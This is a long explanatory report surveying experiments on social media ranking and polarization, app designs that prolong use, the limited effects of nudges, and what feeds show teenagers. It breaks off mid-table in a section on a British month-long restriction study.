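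The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues is better evidence of effects over time. Together, its five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, but the change on a broader index of polarization was only 0.03 standard deviations. Two of the five produced significant reductions on their own: one raised constructive posts and lowered insults and outrage, and the other added news. The trial found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

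### Ranking posts for agreement or accuracy

Other researchers have tested whether ranking affects people's beliefs about particular questions. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a 2026 experiment in which Jason Burton of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues in Germany built a miniature social network. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short arguments about political and social topics, which gave the researchers a record of how different groups responded to each one. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds made from these arguments.

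The researchers compared several ways of choosing and ordering the posts:

- **Engagement-based ranking** favoured posts that got strong reactions.
- **Bridging-based ranking** favoured posts that people from different groups approved of.
- **"Intelligence-based" ranking** favoured posts likely to change beliefs in a way that made the group as a whole more accurate. If people overestimated a country's crime rate, for example, such a system would favour a post that tended to lower their estimates.

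Participants often found highly engaging posts interesting and insightful, but these posts tended to make their beliefs more polarized and less accurate, so people's approval of a post is a poor test of whether it informs them. Neither alternative was best in every case. Bridging brought people closer together on some topics, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy mainly on questions with a known answer.

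The experiment shows that simple changes in ranking can affect people's beliefs immediately after they read a feed. It doesn't show that the effect lasts, or that it would be as large if people also heard from friends and news outlets. A real platform would also struggle to use intelligence-based ranking on many political questions. It can check an estimate of the crime rate, but there is no correct answer to how much a government should spend on prisons. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* suggests that regulation may be necessary because alternative rankings could threaten platforms' business. The evidence so far seems a better reason to run larger trials than to require every platform to use a particular ranking.

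Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) used this to test three feeds on 2,000 Americans over eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of the most prolific and extreme users.

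Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Its users also thought people in their network disliked the other party more, and they were worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. The university's accounts conflict on the direction of this error. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users underestimated their network's tolerance of such posts, while a quotation in the university's release implies that they overestimated it.

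The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. The study's main survey questions were about how people saw others, and its supplement lists voting intentions and opinions on issues such as abortion only as exploratory measures. The study is therefore better evidence about how people perceive political conflict than about their own politics. Those perceptions could still matter, since someone who thinks everyone is furious may stay out of the discussion.

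### Do the experiments contradict each other?

In both the Facebook and X experiments, people who were already using a ranked feed turned it off, and their attitudes did not measurably change. The experiments' findings on whether algorithms affect opinions seem to conflict, but only Gauthier and colleagues turned an algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, therefore called the findings "complementary rather than contradictory" in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

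The two X experiments are harder to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party, but switching between X's own feeds did not. This may be because the content changed by different amounts. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the most hostile posts by about 91% in one group. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues found that choosing the chronological feed removes far less.

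But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the group that saw more hostile posts reacted about as strongly to an increase of only 23%. The results could also differ because the experiments took place a year apart, or because the one by Piccardi and colleagues only accepted people whose feeds contained at least some politics.

On Facebook, switching to the chronological feed reduced the incivility people saw, which might make them warmer towards their opponents, but increased political and untrustworthy content, which might do the reverse. These effects could offset each other, so finding no change on average doesn't rule out either one.

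The experiments also measured different kinds of attitude. Many people have belonged to the same party for decades, while their view of a current investigation may depend on what they read last week. It isn't surprising that seven weeks on X changed views of current investigations more easily than party affiliation. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to run the same test of switching the algorithm on at other platforms, which would help show how much of their result is specific to X.

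### Could effects of this size decide an election?

A 5.5-point shift in opinion about the Trump investigations does not mean an equal shift in votes. Those whose views changed were mostly Republicans and independents, many of whom may have planned to vote for Trump anyway. Partisanship did not change. The shift occurred only among people who had previously used the chronological feed, a minority of the sample. Only about a fifth of American adults say they use X.

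Small effects can still matter when an election is close. Suppose a state has 5 million voters, 1 million of them use X, and the feed persuades one in 200 of those users to switch from candidate A to candidate B. Each of those 5,000 people takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so the margin changes by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race. The one-in-200 figure is invented, since none of these experiments established how many votes a feed changes.

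The closest evidence on votes comes from an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also removes friends' messages, groups and advertisements, so even a statistically significant result would not have isolated the effect of ranking.

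A platform can also influence who votes. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections that tested messages encouraging Facebook users to vote, with 61 million users as subjects. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or about one user in a thousand, and led another 280,000 to vote through their friends' influence. Such a message raises turnout without helping either side if supporters of both parties respond equally, but a platform that showed it mainly to one party's supporters could change a close result without changing anyone's opinion.

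Research on misinformation also gives reason to doubt that social media has large effects. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. But he did not assign people to different feeds, so his results cannot isolate the effect of an algorithm.

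Experiments on individual users can also miss effects that reach everyone at once. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking teaches people which posts spread and so gradually changes what they write. European parties said Facebook's 2018 formula had changed their posts in this way. People on the chronological feed read those posts too, so comparing them with other users can miss the effect. To measure it, a platform would have to change its ranking for whole regions or countries at different times and track both what politicians post there and what voters think.

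## Can interface design change how much people use an app?

Small changes to an app's interface can affect how long people use it, even if the feed algorithm stays the same. Danish teenagers who had to wait six seconds before opening a social media app cut their daily use by about a third. But when TikTok tested a prompt for teenagers who had used the app for an hour, their daily use fell by only 1.5 minutes.

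### How features prolong use

Infinite scroll removes a point where users would have to decide whether to continue. Readers who reach the end of a page of search results have to open the next page to see more, but a feed with infinite scroll loads more posts before they reach the bottom.

Autoplay makes continuing the default without changing the viewer's options. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. With autoplay off, the next-episode button still appears, but nothing plays until the viewer presses it.

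Notifications give people who have left an app a reason to return, such as news that someone has reacted to their post. Streaks penalize staying away. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other something and resets the count to zero if they miss a day, so two teenagers may open the app every day even when they have nothing to say to each other. Like counts encourage repeated checking, because someone who has just posted a photo doesn't know when likes will arrive and may find a few more each time they look.

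*The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued features like these on 17 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. The platforms included shops and reference sites as well as social media. In the spring and summer of 2024, the researchers opened accounts as a 17-year-old girl in Europe and recorded themselves using each website and app. They then stayed away for a week to see which notifications arrived, came back, and deleted the accounts.

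Researchers identified 63 designs that prolong use and grouped them by strategy. Streaks and countdowns pressure users, while like counts and teasers entice them. Autoplay and infinite scroll lull them into continuing. Other designs trap users by making it hard to leave. Logging in to TikTok took one step, but logging out took five, and the researchers had to use a search engine to find out how.

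They counted 583 instances across the 17 platforms, 334 in apps and 249 on websites. According to a 2024 version of the paper, TikTok's app had the most, with 36, and Apple's App Store had the fewest, with 9. Social media apps averaged 27.5, compared with 14.8 for shopping apps.

These counts do not show how much time each design adds. A search box that suggests searches and an endless feed each count as one instance, though the feed probably keeps people longer. The counts also depend on judgement. When two of the researchers first applied the definitions separately, they disagreed so often that the team had to rewrite the definitions. To find out how a feature affects people's use of an app, researchers have to change the feature and measure the result.

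### Habit and self-control

Someone who spends three hours a day on an app may enjoy it. *Digital addiction* (2026), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, provides a way to separate enjoyment from use that people would rather avoid, using a model of habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means that a person ends up using the app more than they planned.

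A habit alone need not be bad, since people also form habits they are glad to have. The trouble comes from the combination, because each lapse of self-control strengthens the habit. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a person's daily use might follow this rule:

minutes today = 60 + temptation + 0.25 × minutes yesterday

With no temptation, use settles at 80 minutes a day, because 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 80. If temptation adds 15 minutes, use settles at 100 minutes, which is 20 more than without it, because 60 + 15 + 0.25 × 100 = 100.

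To measure the two parts, the researchers ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook ads. An app on participants' Android phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test whether habit played a part, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. The group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal once the payments stopped, but six weeks later they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

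To test self-control, the study let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. The phone closed the app once they reached the limit. Limits were optional, but 89% of the group set one, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests that some expected to have trouble sticking to their plans without it.

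Allcott and colleagues then fitted their model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate depends on how much people would use the apps with perfect self-control, which nobody can observe directly. The limits reduced use by less than half that amount, likely in part because participants underestimated their future use and some versions of the tool let them extend a limit on the spot.

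The effect of self-control problems varied widely. They added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% wanted no change in their phone use in general, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. A strict limit for everyone would therefore burden many people who have little to gain from it.

People can overuse an app and still be glad to have it. The researchers estimate that overuse costs American users roughly $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay.

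The experiment did not change any design feature of the apps, so the 31% does not isolate the effect of addictive design, although it is sometimes taken as a measure of it. People might struggle to put down an app that had no autoplay or streaks, as they do with a novel. The figure also includes time in web browsers, and it predates much of the growth of short videos. Participants were 34 years old on average. Results for those under 30 were similar, but the study included nobody under 18.

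### Interrupting teenagers as they open an app

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports on an experiment with 269 people aged 13 to 17 who installed an app called one sec on their iPhones in the autumn of 2024. For two weeks the app only recorded their social media use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks it interrupted them when they opened a social media app. The authority randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of interruption.

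| Group | What happened on opening an app | Change in daily use | Extra uninterrupted time at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Every fifth time, two questions: why they wanted to open it and how they felt | Little change | None |
| Planning | Every time, they chose how long to stay. When the time ran out, they had to do a small task to get more | −31% | 16.5 minutes |
| Waiting | Every time, they waited six seconds and then chose whether to go on | −36% | 14.8 minutes |

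Use fell immediately and stayed lower for all four weeks. Before the interruptions began, participants spent an average of 52 minutes of the school day on social media. During school hours, the interruptions roughly halved participants' tendency to open social media, and the planning and waiting groups spent about 40% less time on it.

The interruptions mainly reduced the number of short visits. The waiting group opened social media 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time, which suggests that many of the visits they gave up had been quick checks, perhaps made without much thought. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a separate write-up of the experiment, reports slightly higher overall reductions of 33.8% for planning and 38.0% for waiting. It adds that participants made fewer attempts to open the apps and gave up more often when interrupted.

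The extra time at night is the increase in the gap between a person's last use of social media one day and their first use the next. The authority calls it "potential sleep", as the app couldn't detect whether anyone was asleep. The app recorded only the apps that participants had linked to it on their phones, so if someone moved from TikTok on a phone to TikTok on a laptop, the data would show a reduction in use.

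The experiment had no group without interruptions, so the authority compared each person's use with their own use in the first two weeks. Use might have fallen anyway, for example because schoolwork increased during the term. But the reflection group had the same recording app during the same autumn, and its use hardly changed, so something other than the season must explain most of the one-third fall in the other two groups. The comparison is weaker evidence about reflection itself, because the reflection questions appeared only a fifth as often as the other interruptions.

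Only 22 of the 269 participants (8.2%) had dropped out by the end. The authority's technical appendix shows that the rate was lowest in the waiting group, at 6 of 93, so the wait does not seem to have made people quit. But participants had a reason to stay, because those who finished received a gift card worth about €54. They were also volunteers, 70% of them girls, and may have been keener than most teenagers to cut down. The developer of one sec, who sells the app to the public, was a partner in the study.

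Participants' reports of their well-being, their ties to friends and their satisfaction with social media did not change. The paper presents this as good news, because using social media less did not make them feel worse off. But four weeks of much lower use did not make them feel noticeably better either. Only 208 of the 269 participants answered the final survey, so the average could miss changes among the other 61.

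### TikTok's test of its own prompt

TikTok gave teenagers a default daily prompt after 60 minutes of use. In a test, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to a lawsuit that Kentucky filed against the company in October 2024. The state had redacted that passage, but reporters could copy the text underneath. Louisville Public Media (2024) published excerpts, in which the complaint calls the effect "negligible".

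*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reported that TikTok's first measure of success for the tool was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The complaint alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. If so, TikTok would have reconsidered an interruption as effective as the Danish wait.

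A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. The public knows about the test only from a summary by TikTok's opponent in court, and the news reports don't say how long it ran or how many users it included. Still, TikTok did not give a different figure in its reply to Allyn and colleagues, and the result is plausible for a prompt that people could dismiss.

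The prompt's timing alone does not explain its small effect. The prompt appeared after an hour, so it could not affect the first hour. But if teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes, at least 48.5 of those minutes came after the first hour, and the prompt removed at most about 3% of that later time.

The Danish and TikTok results differ for reasons besides design. The Danes had volunteered for a study of their social media habits, whereas a test by TikTok would normally include users who didn't want to cut down. The Danish interruptions also applied to every social media app the participants had linked, so they couldn't avoid the interruptions by switching from TikTok to Instagram. To compare the designs fairly, a platform would have to test a prompt and a delay on randomly chosen groups of its own users.

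### Switching autoplay off

Autoplay is easier to test, because Netflix lets people turn it off. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) studied 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Researchers randomly chose half to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, while the others left it on. They then compared each group's viewing with its previous six months, using records that participants requested from Netflix and shared with them.

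Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter. The gap between episodes grew by about 24 seconds, which is far too little to account for the lost viewing, so people must mostly have stopped earlier in the evening or chosen not to start another episode. They did not wait longer before their next session.

With 38 people in each group, the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller than 21 minutes. Most participants shared their accounts with other people. The researchers excluded anyone who had turned autoplay off before, which probably left out some of the people who most disliked it. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth the extra viewing, though they gave their opinions before learning the results.

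The effect on a social media feed could be different. A television episode may last an hour, and its end is a natural place to stop. A TikTok video may last eight seconds, and the user already has to swipe to see the next one. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested modified versions of TikTok's website with 20 people in a laboratory. In one version, each video stayed paused until the user pressed play. In another, the feed stopped after a set number of videos and users had to ask for more.

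Having to press play raised people's sense of control from 4.56 to 5.25 on a questionnaire. Breaking the feed into pages raised it to only 4.75, which could easily be due to chance. But participants preferred the pages. One said they opened TikTok to be "carried along" and that having to start every video would be frustrating. The study cannot show whether either change makes people stop sooner, because the researchers ended every session after 4 to 12 minutes.

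### How well do nudges work in general?

All these changes leave the app available, so most of them count as nudges. Researchers have tested nudges in hundreds of other settings, from canteens to tax letters, but disagree about how well they work on average.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), it pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of that size small to medium. If that estimate were right, nudges would be a cheap and dependable way to change behaviour.

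The average published effect depends on which studies are published. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams test it on 50 people with a comparison group of the same size. A trial that small gives a statistically significant result only if it happens to find an effect of at least about 0.4. If journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, the published average will be above 0.4, several times the true effect. This is called publication bias.

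In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how many unimpressive results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The table gives their main estimates by type of nudge.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Plausible range after correction |
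|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as a label | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Structure, such as a default or extra effort | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than these results. They found evidence against an average effect for information and assistance, but the data on structure were inconclusive. Effects also varied a good deal from study to study, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to pooling such different interventions at all, because an average over default settings, food labels and reminder letters doesn't describe any of them.

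In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the guesswork about missing studies by obtaining every trial from two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which distorts results more when trials are small, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

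An effect of 1.4 points is still real, and worth having if a letter costs almost nothing. But results in other fields have been similarly disappointing. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence for behavioral climate interventions without financial incentives also disappears after correction for publication bias.

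These findings are a reason to expect smaller effects than the app experiments' headline figures. The Netflix study was a small trial, and published results from such trials tend to be too large. TikTok's test, by contrast, was internal, and the company had no plans to publish it. The Danish result is harder to dismiss because a fall of a third is very large and occurred in two separate groups. The effect may be larger than a typical nudge's because the interruptions were repeated so often. A tax reminder arrives once or twice, while the Danish teenagers typically opened social media 50 times a day at the start of the study, and those in the planning and waiting groups were interrupted almost every time.

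### Why friction and defaults may outperform reminders

When a reminder appears in the middle of a feed, the next video is still the easiest choice because the user has to act to stop. With autoplay off, the user has to act to continue, so anyone who is tired or undecided is more likely to stop. TikTok showed teenagers its prompt by default, but the prompt was only a reminder.

A delay before an app opens adds a little effort, usually called friction, and may also weaken the temptation to use it. Allcott and colleagues argue that people are less tempted by something they can have in a few minutes than by something they can have now. Someone who has to wait before returning to Instagram will make a choice closer to the one they would have made that morning. Even for someone who opens the app 50 times a day, a six-second wait adds up to only five minutes.

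Friction when an app opens may also help with habitual use, because a person who reaches for the phone without thinking hasn't yet seen anything interesting and so has less to give up. This fits the Danish finding that people made fewer visits but stayed longer on the ones they chose to make. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wait. The screen also told participants how often they had opened the app in the past 24 hours and asked whether they still wanted to continue, and either could have contributed.

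Reminders also become less effective as people get used to them. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) notes that interventions against infinite scrolling work at first, but users become desensitised. Reminders may also tell people what they already know. More than half of the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment thought they used their phones too much before anyone suggested it.

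Not all the evidence favours friction. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of interrupting 104 people who had been scrolling through short videos for 15 minutes. One was a pop-up suggesting a break. The others made the picture steadily harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more, over three and a half minutes. People stopped soonest after the pop-up, and it worked best for the most impulsive participants. But people who didn't stop straight away soon rated the pop-up lower, while ratings of the fading picture held up longest.

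That study lasted a week and compared the interruptions only with each other, so it doesn't show how much any of them reduced scrolling overall. But it suggests that a clear message can work better than friction that is too gradual to notice. People in the Danish planning group also received reminders when their chosen time ran out, and their use fell almost as much as the waiting group's. The reminders were about a limit the person had just set, and they took some effort to ignore.

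Whether people want to use an app less probably matters more than whether it shows them a pop-up or makes them pause. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. A teenager who wants to spend less time on TikTok may welcome a six-second pause to change her mind, while one who doesn't will wait and then open the app.

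If a tool adds too much friction, people get annoyed and abandon it. Apple's and Google's built-in time limits avoid this by letting users override them immediately, which also makes them easy to ignore. In their experiment, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned whether people could extend a limit immediately, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all. They are still analysing that comparison and describe the right amount of friction as an open question.

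## What do feeds show children and teenagers, and does it harm them?

Researchers who register accounts as 13-year-olds often come across harmful videos within minutes, and the feed then shows more of whatever the accounts watch. The effects on real teenagers are harder to establish. Teenagers who use social media compulsively tend to have worse mental health, but that doesn't show which causes which. In most experiments, researchers ask individuals to cut down, so the results can't show what would happen if a whole school or country did.

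### What accounts registered as minors see

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) compared accounts registered as 13 and 18 years old on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. In the simplest test, an account scrolled through 300 videos, watching each for about 20 seconds, without liking, searching or commenting. The researchers judged 15% of YouTube's recommendations to the 13-year-old's account harmful, compared with 8.2% for the 18-year-old's. On TikTok the figures were 7.8% and 5.7%. The first harmful video reached the younger accounts after about three minutes on YouTube and four on TikTok.

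"Harmful" covered a wide range, including spam and misinformation. Most of the harmful videos were graded low severity, which included stand-up comedy about politics and parodies of controversial podcasters. None of YouTube's recommendations to the 13-year-old in this test received the highest severity grade. The researchers also chose the least restrictive parental settings YouTube offered, to imitate a child with little parental supervision.

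Despite the headline figures, the evidence is too weak to conclude that platforms show children worse videos than adults. When other YouTube accounts searched for a few terms between bouts of scrolling, the harmful share was 8% at age 13 and 8.3% at age 18. Searching may have changed the recommendations, or two feeds may differ this much by chance. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, also found minimal differences between youth and adult accounts in their preliminary results. Even equal exposure would be a failure, though, because platforms say they filter minors' feeds more strictly.

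Feeds can change much more once an account shows an interest. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping everything else. TikTok showed all three accounts sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. Within 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely about mental health, and up to half the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did within three hours.

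Amnesty International then gave 12 automated accounts less extreme viewing histories. When 4.9% of the videos an account had watched were sad, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad. When 7.6% were sad, the share of sad recommendations was 16%. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, and because each figure is based on about 400 recommendations, the difference between 13% and 16% could be chance. But the share tended to rise as the accounts watched more sad videos, as one would expect if the feed were responding to what they watched. The feed responded less strongly to videos about self-harm.

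TikTok has told EU regulators that it prevents concentrations of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness. The manual accounts showed no sign that it does. Amnesty International invited TikTok to comment on its main findings and received no response before publication.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, spent six months collecting 186,727 videos recommended to simulated teenagers on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. They classed 6.11% as potentially harmful, and just over half of those as sexual exploitation imagery of children. Both apps have a Youth Mode, which blocked every harmful video in the researchers' tests. But only 30–41% of the adolescents they surveyed used it, mainly because the others found it unnecessary or too restrictive. Making Youth Mode the default might protect more teenagers than improving its filter, because people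 rarely change settings like this.

The 6.11% figure may be too high. Zhou and colleagues used an AI classifier that wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos in a test. In a feed where nearly every video is harmless, that error rate produces about three false alarms per 100 videos. Unless people corrected these errors, the true share of harmful videos could be nearer 3% than 6%.

### Advertising that the law doesn't count

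The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer someone's interests or traits. The Act counts something as an advertisement only if the platform is paid to promote it. If a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick on TikTok, the ban doesn't cover the video because TikTok isn't paid to promote it.

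In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested what this leaves out. In December 2025 they ran pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany with the same gender and interest, one registered as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. For a day, the accounts searched for videos on their interest, watched them to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. They then used the For You feed for an hour a day over ten days, engaging with videos on that interest and skipping the rest. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. The table adds up the results for the beauty, fitness and gaming pairs.

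| | Three minors' accounts | Three adults' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal advertisements, paid for through TikTok | 28 | 515 |
| Share of these matching the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Other promotional posts | 237 | 566 |
| Share of these matching the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

TikTok seems to have followed the law. It showed the minors few formal advertisements, and those rarely matched their interests. The other promotional posts closely matched their interests, and creators had labelled only 14 of these 237 posts as commercial. About a quarter of the videos shown to the 16-year-old interested in beauty were commercial, compared with about one in twenty for the minors interested in fitness and gaming.

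Solarova and colleagues stress that this matching was five to eight times stronger than for adults' formal advertisements, which are a different kind of content. For the same kind of promotional post, the adults' feeds matched their interests nearly as well. The simplest explanation is that the feed shows more make-up videos to someone who likes them, including paid ones, without having to recognise those as advertising. The effect on a teenager may be the same as that of targeted advertising, but TikTok would have to detect unlabelled promotions before it could stop recommending them by interest. The researchers' own classifier identified the type of advertisement correctly in about nine cases out of ten, which suggests that this is feasible. Their paper doesn't report how long the first advertisement took to appear or any reply from TikTok.

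### What artificial accounts leave out

TikTok has objected to similar research on how it presents China. A spokesperson said that fake accounts acting in a prescribed way do "not reflect real users' experience", according to Radio Free Asia's *TikTok promotes pro-China bias on Tibet, Taiwan, Uyghurs*. The objection partly applies here too. Few teenagers would rewatch every sad video and skip every joke, as Amnesty International's researcher did. A new account also lacks a real user's friends on the app, years of history and range of interests, so its feed may be unusually easy to steer.

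Another problem is that accounts meant to represent different kinds of people usually differ in both profile and behaviour, so an auditor can't tell which the platform responded to (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*). Morosini and colleagues had a language model play a fixed character on X and choose what to like or follow, while they varied only the age, gender or location on the profile. The same method could test whether a platform treats a declared 13-year-old differently from an adult who behaves identically. It still couldn't show how a typical 13-year-old behaves, because the model's choices would only be a guess at what a child would do.

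An audit therefore shows how a feed responds to certain behaviour, but not how many teenagers behave that way. Finding that out requires records from real users. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, had such records. Roughly 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts from her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm, according to a Politico report that Amnesty International quotes. The coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. A Meta representative told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves. This single case doesn't show how common such feeds are.

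### Hours of use and compulsive use

Studies of harm often measure total time, so an hour of messaging friends counts the same as an hour of scrolling that someone wanted to stop. Compulsive use means difficulty stopping, distress when the app is unavailable, or use that crowds out other parts of life.

In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, Xiao, Meng and colleagues followed 4,285 American children for four years from about the age of ten, asking them repeatedly about signs of compulsive use. Nearly a third reported increasingly compulsive use of social media. By the end, their risk of suicidal behaviour was about twice that of children whose compulsive use had stayed low. Total screen time at the start, by contrast, did not predict suicidal behaviour.

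This is a reason to ask teenagers whether they can stop, as well as how much time they spend, but it doesn't establish that compulsive use caused the harm. An unhappy child may turn to a phone for relief and find it hard to put down, or family conflict could cause both the unhappiness and the compulsive use. One 14-year-old in a British study described watching funny TikTok videos when upset, to feel better. If many teenagers do the same, heavy use will be associated with distress even where the videos help.

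Daily records at least let researchers compare a teenager with herself. *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health* (Bernard, 2026) describes a study of 479 Dutch 14- to 18-year-olds who answered questions every day for 100 days about their social media use, well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. Heavier use was associated with generally worse results on the last three measures for almost 60% of them, and with a mix of better and worse results for 13.6%.

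The results also differed by app. More time on TikTok, YouTube and, to a slightly lesser extent, Instagram tended to go with worse scores, while time on WhatsApp and Snapchat was more often linked to no difference or to better scores. The first three rely heavily on recommendations and the other two mainly connect friends, so ranked feeds could plausibly explain the difference. But the apps differ in many other ways, and the direction of cause is again unclear, because teenagers may message more on days when they already feel close to their friends and scroll more when they feel alone.

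### What the companies' own research measured

Platforms have better data than outside researchers, and some of their internal findings have leaked. According to the best known, a 2019 slide from the documents Frances Haugen copied, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Solarova and colleagues treat her disclosures as confirmation that Facebook knew appearance-related content harms girls' self-esteem.

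The slide reported what girls said about Instagram's effect on them, not a measured effect. Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. It also said that on 11 of the 12 subjects in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more struggling girls said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. Meta was right that the slide couldn't establish cause, but the same is true of the 11 favourable results it quoted in its defence.

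A second study, called Project Mercury, came closer to testing whether social media use causes harm. American school districts suing several platforms described it in a filing that became public in November 2025. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts accuse Meta of burying the result. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, and staff had suggested that negative press coverage influenced the answers.

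People who give up an app know they have done so, and those who have heard that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. That expectation could bias any study of this kind, including those with reassuring results. The published finding concerned Facebook users in general, so it is weaker evidence about teenagers than its use in a lawsuit over harm to young people suggests.

### A month of restrictions in Britain

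In May 2026 several hundred British families tried restricting social media for a month. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the study from the research company Savanta and published the report, *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), in July. Savanta interviewed 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents in 309 households before the month began, and in 307 of those households afterwards. Parents used phone settings to limit Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit. WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available. A comparison group of 78 households changed nothing.

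| Restriction | Kept to it completely | Main benefit reported | Main difficulty reported |
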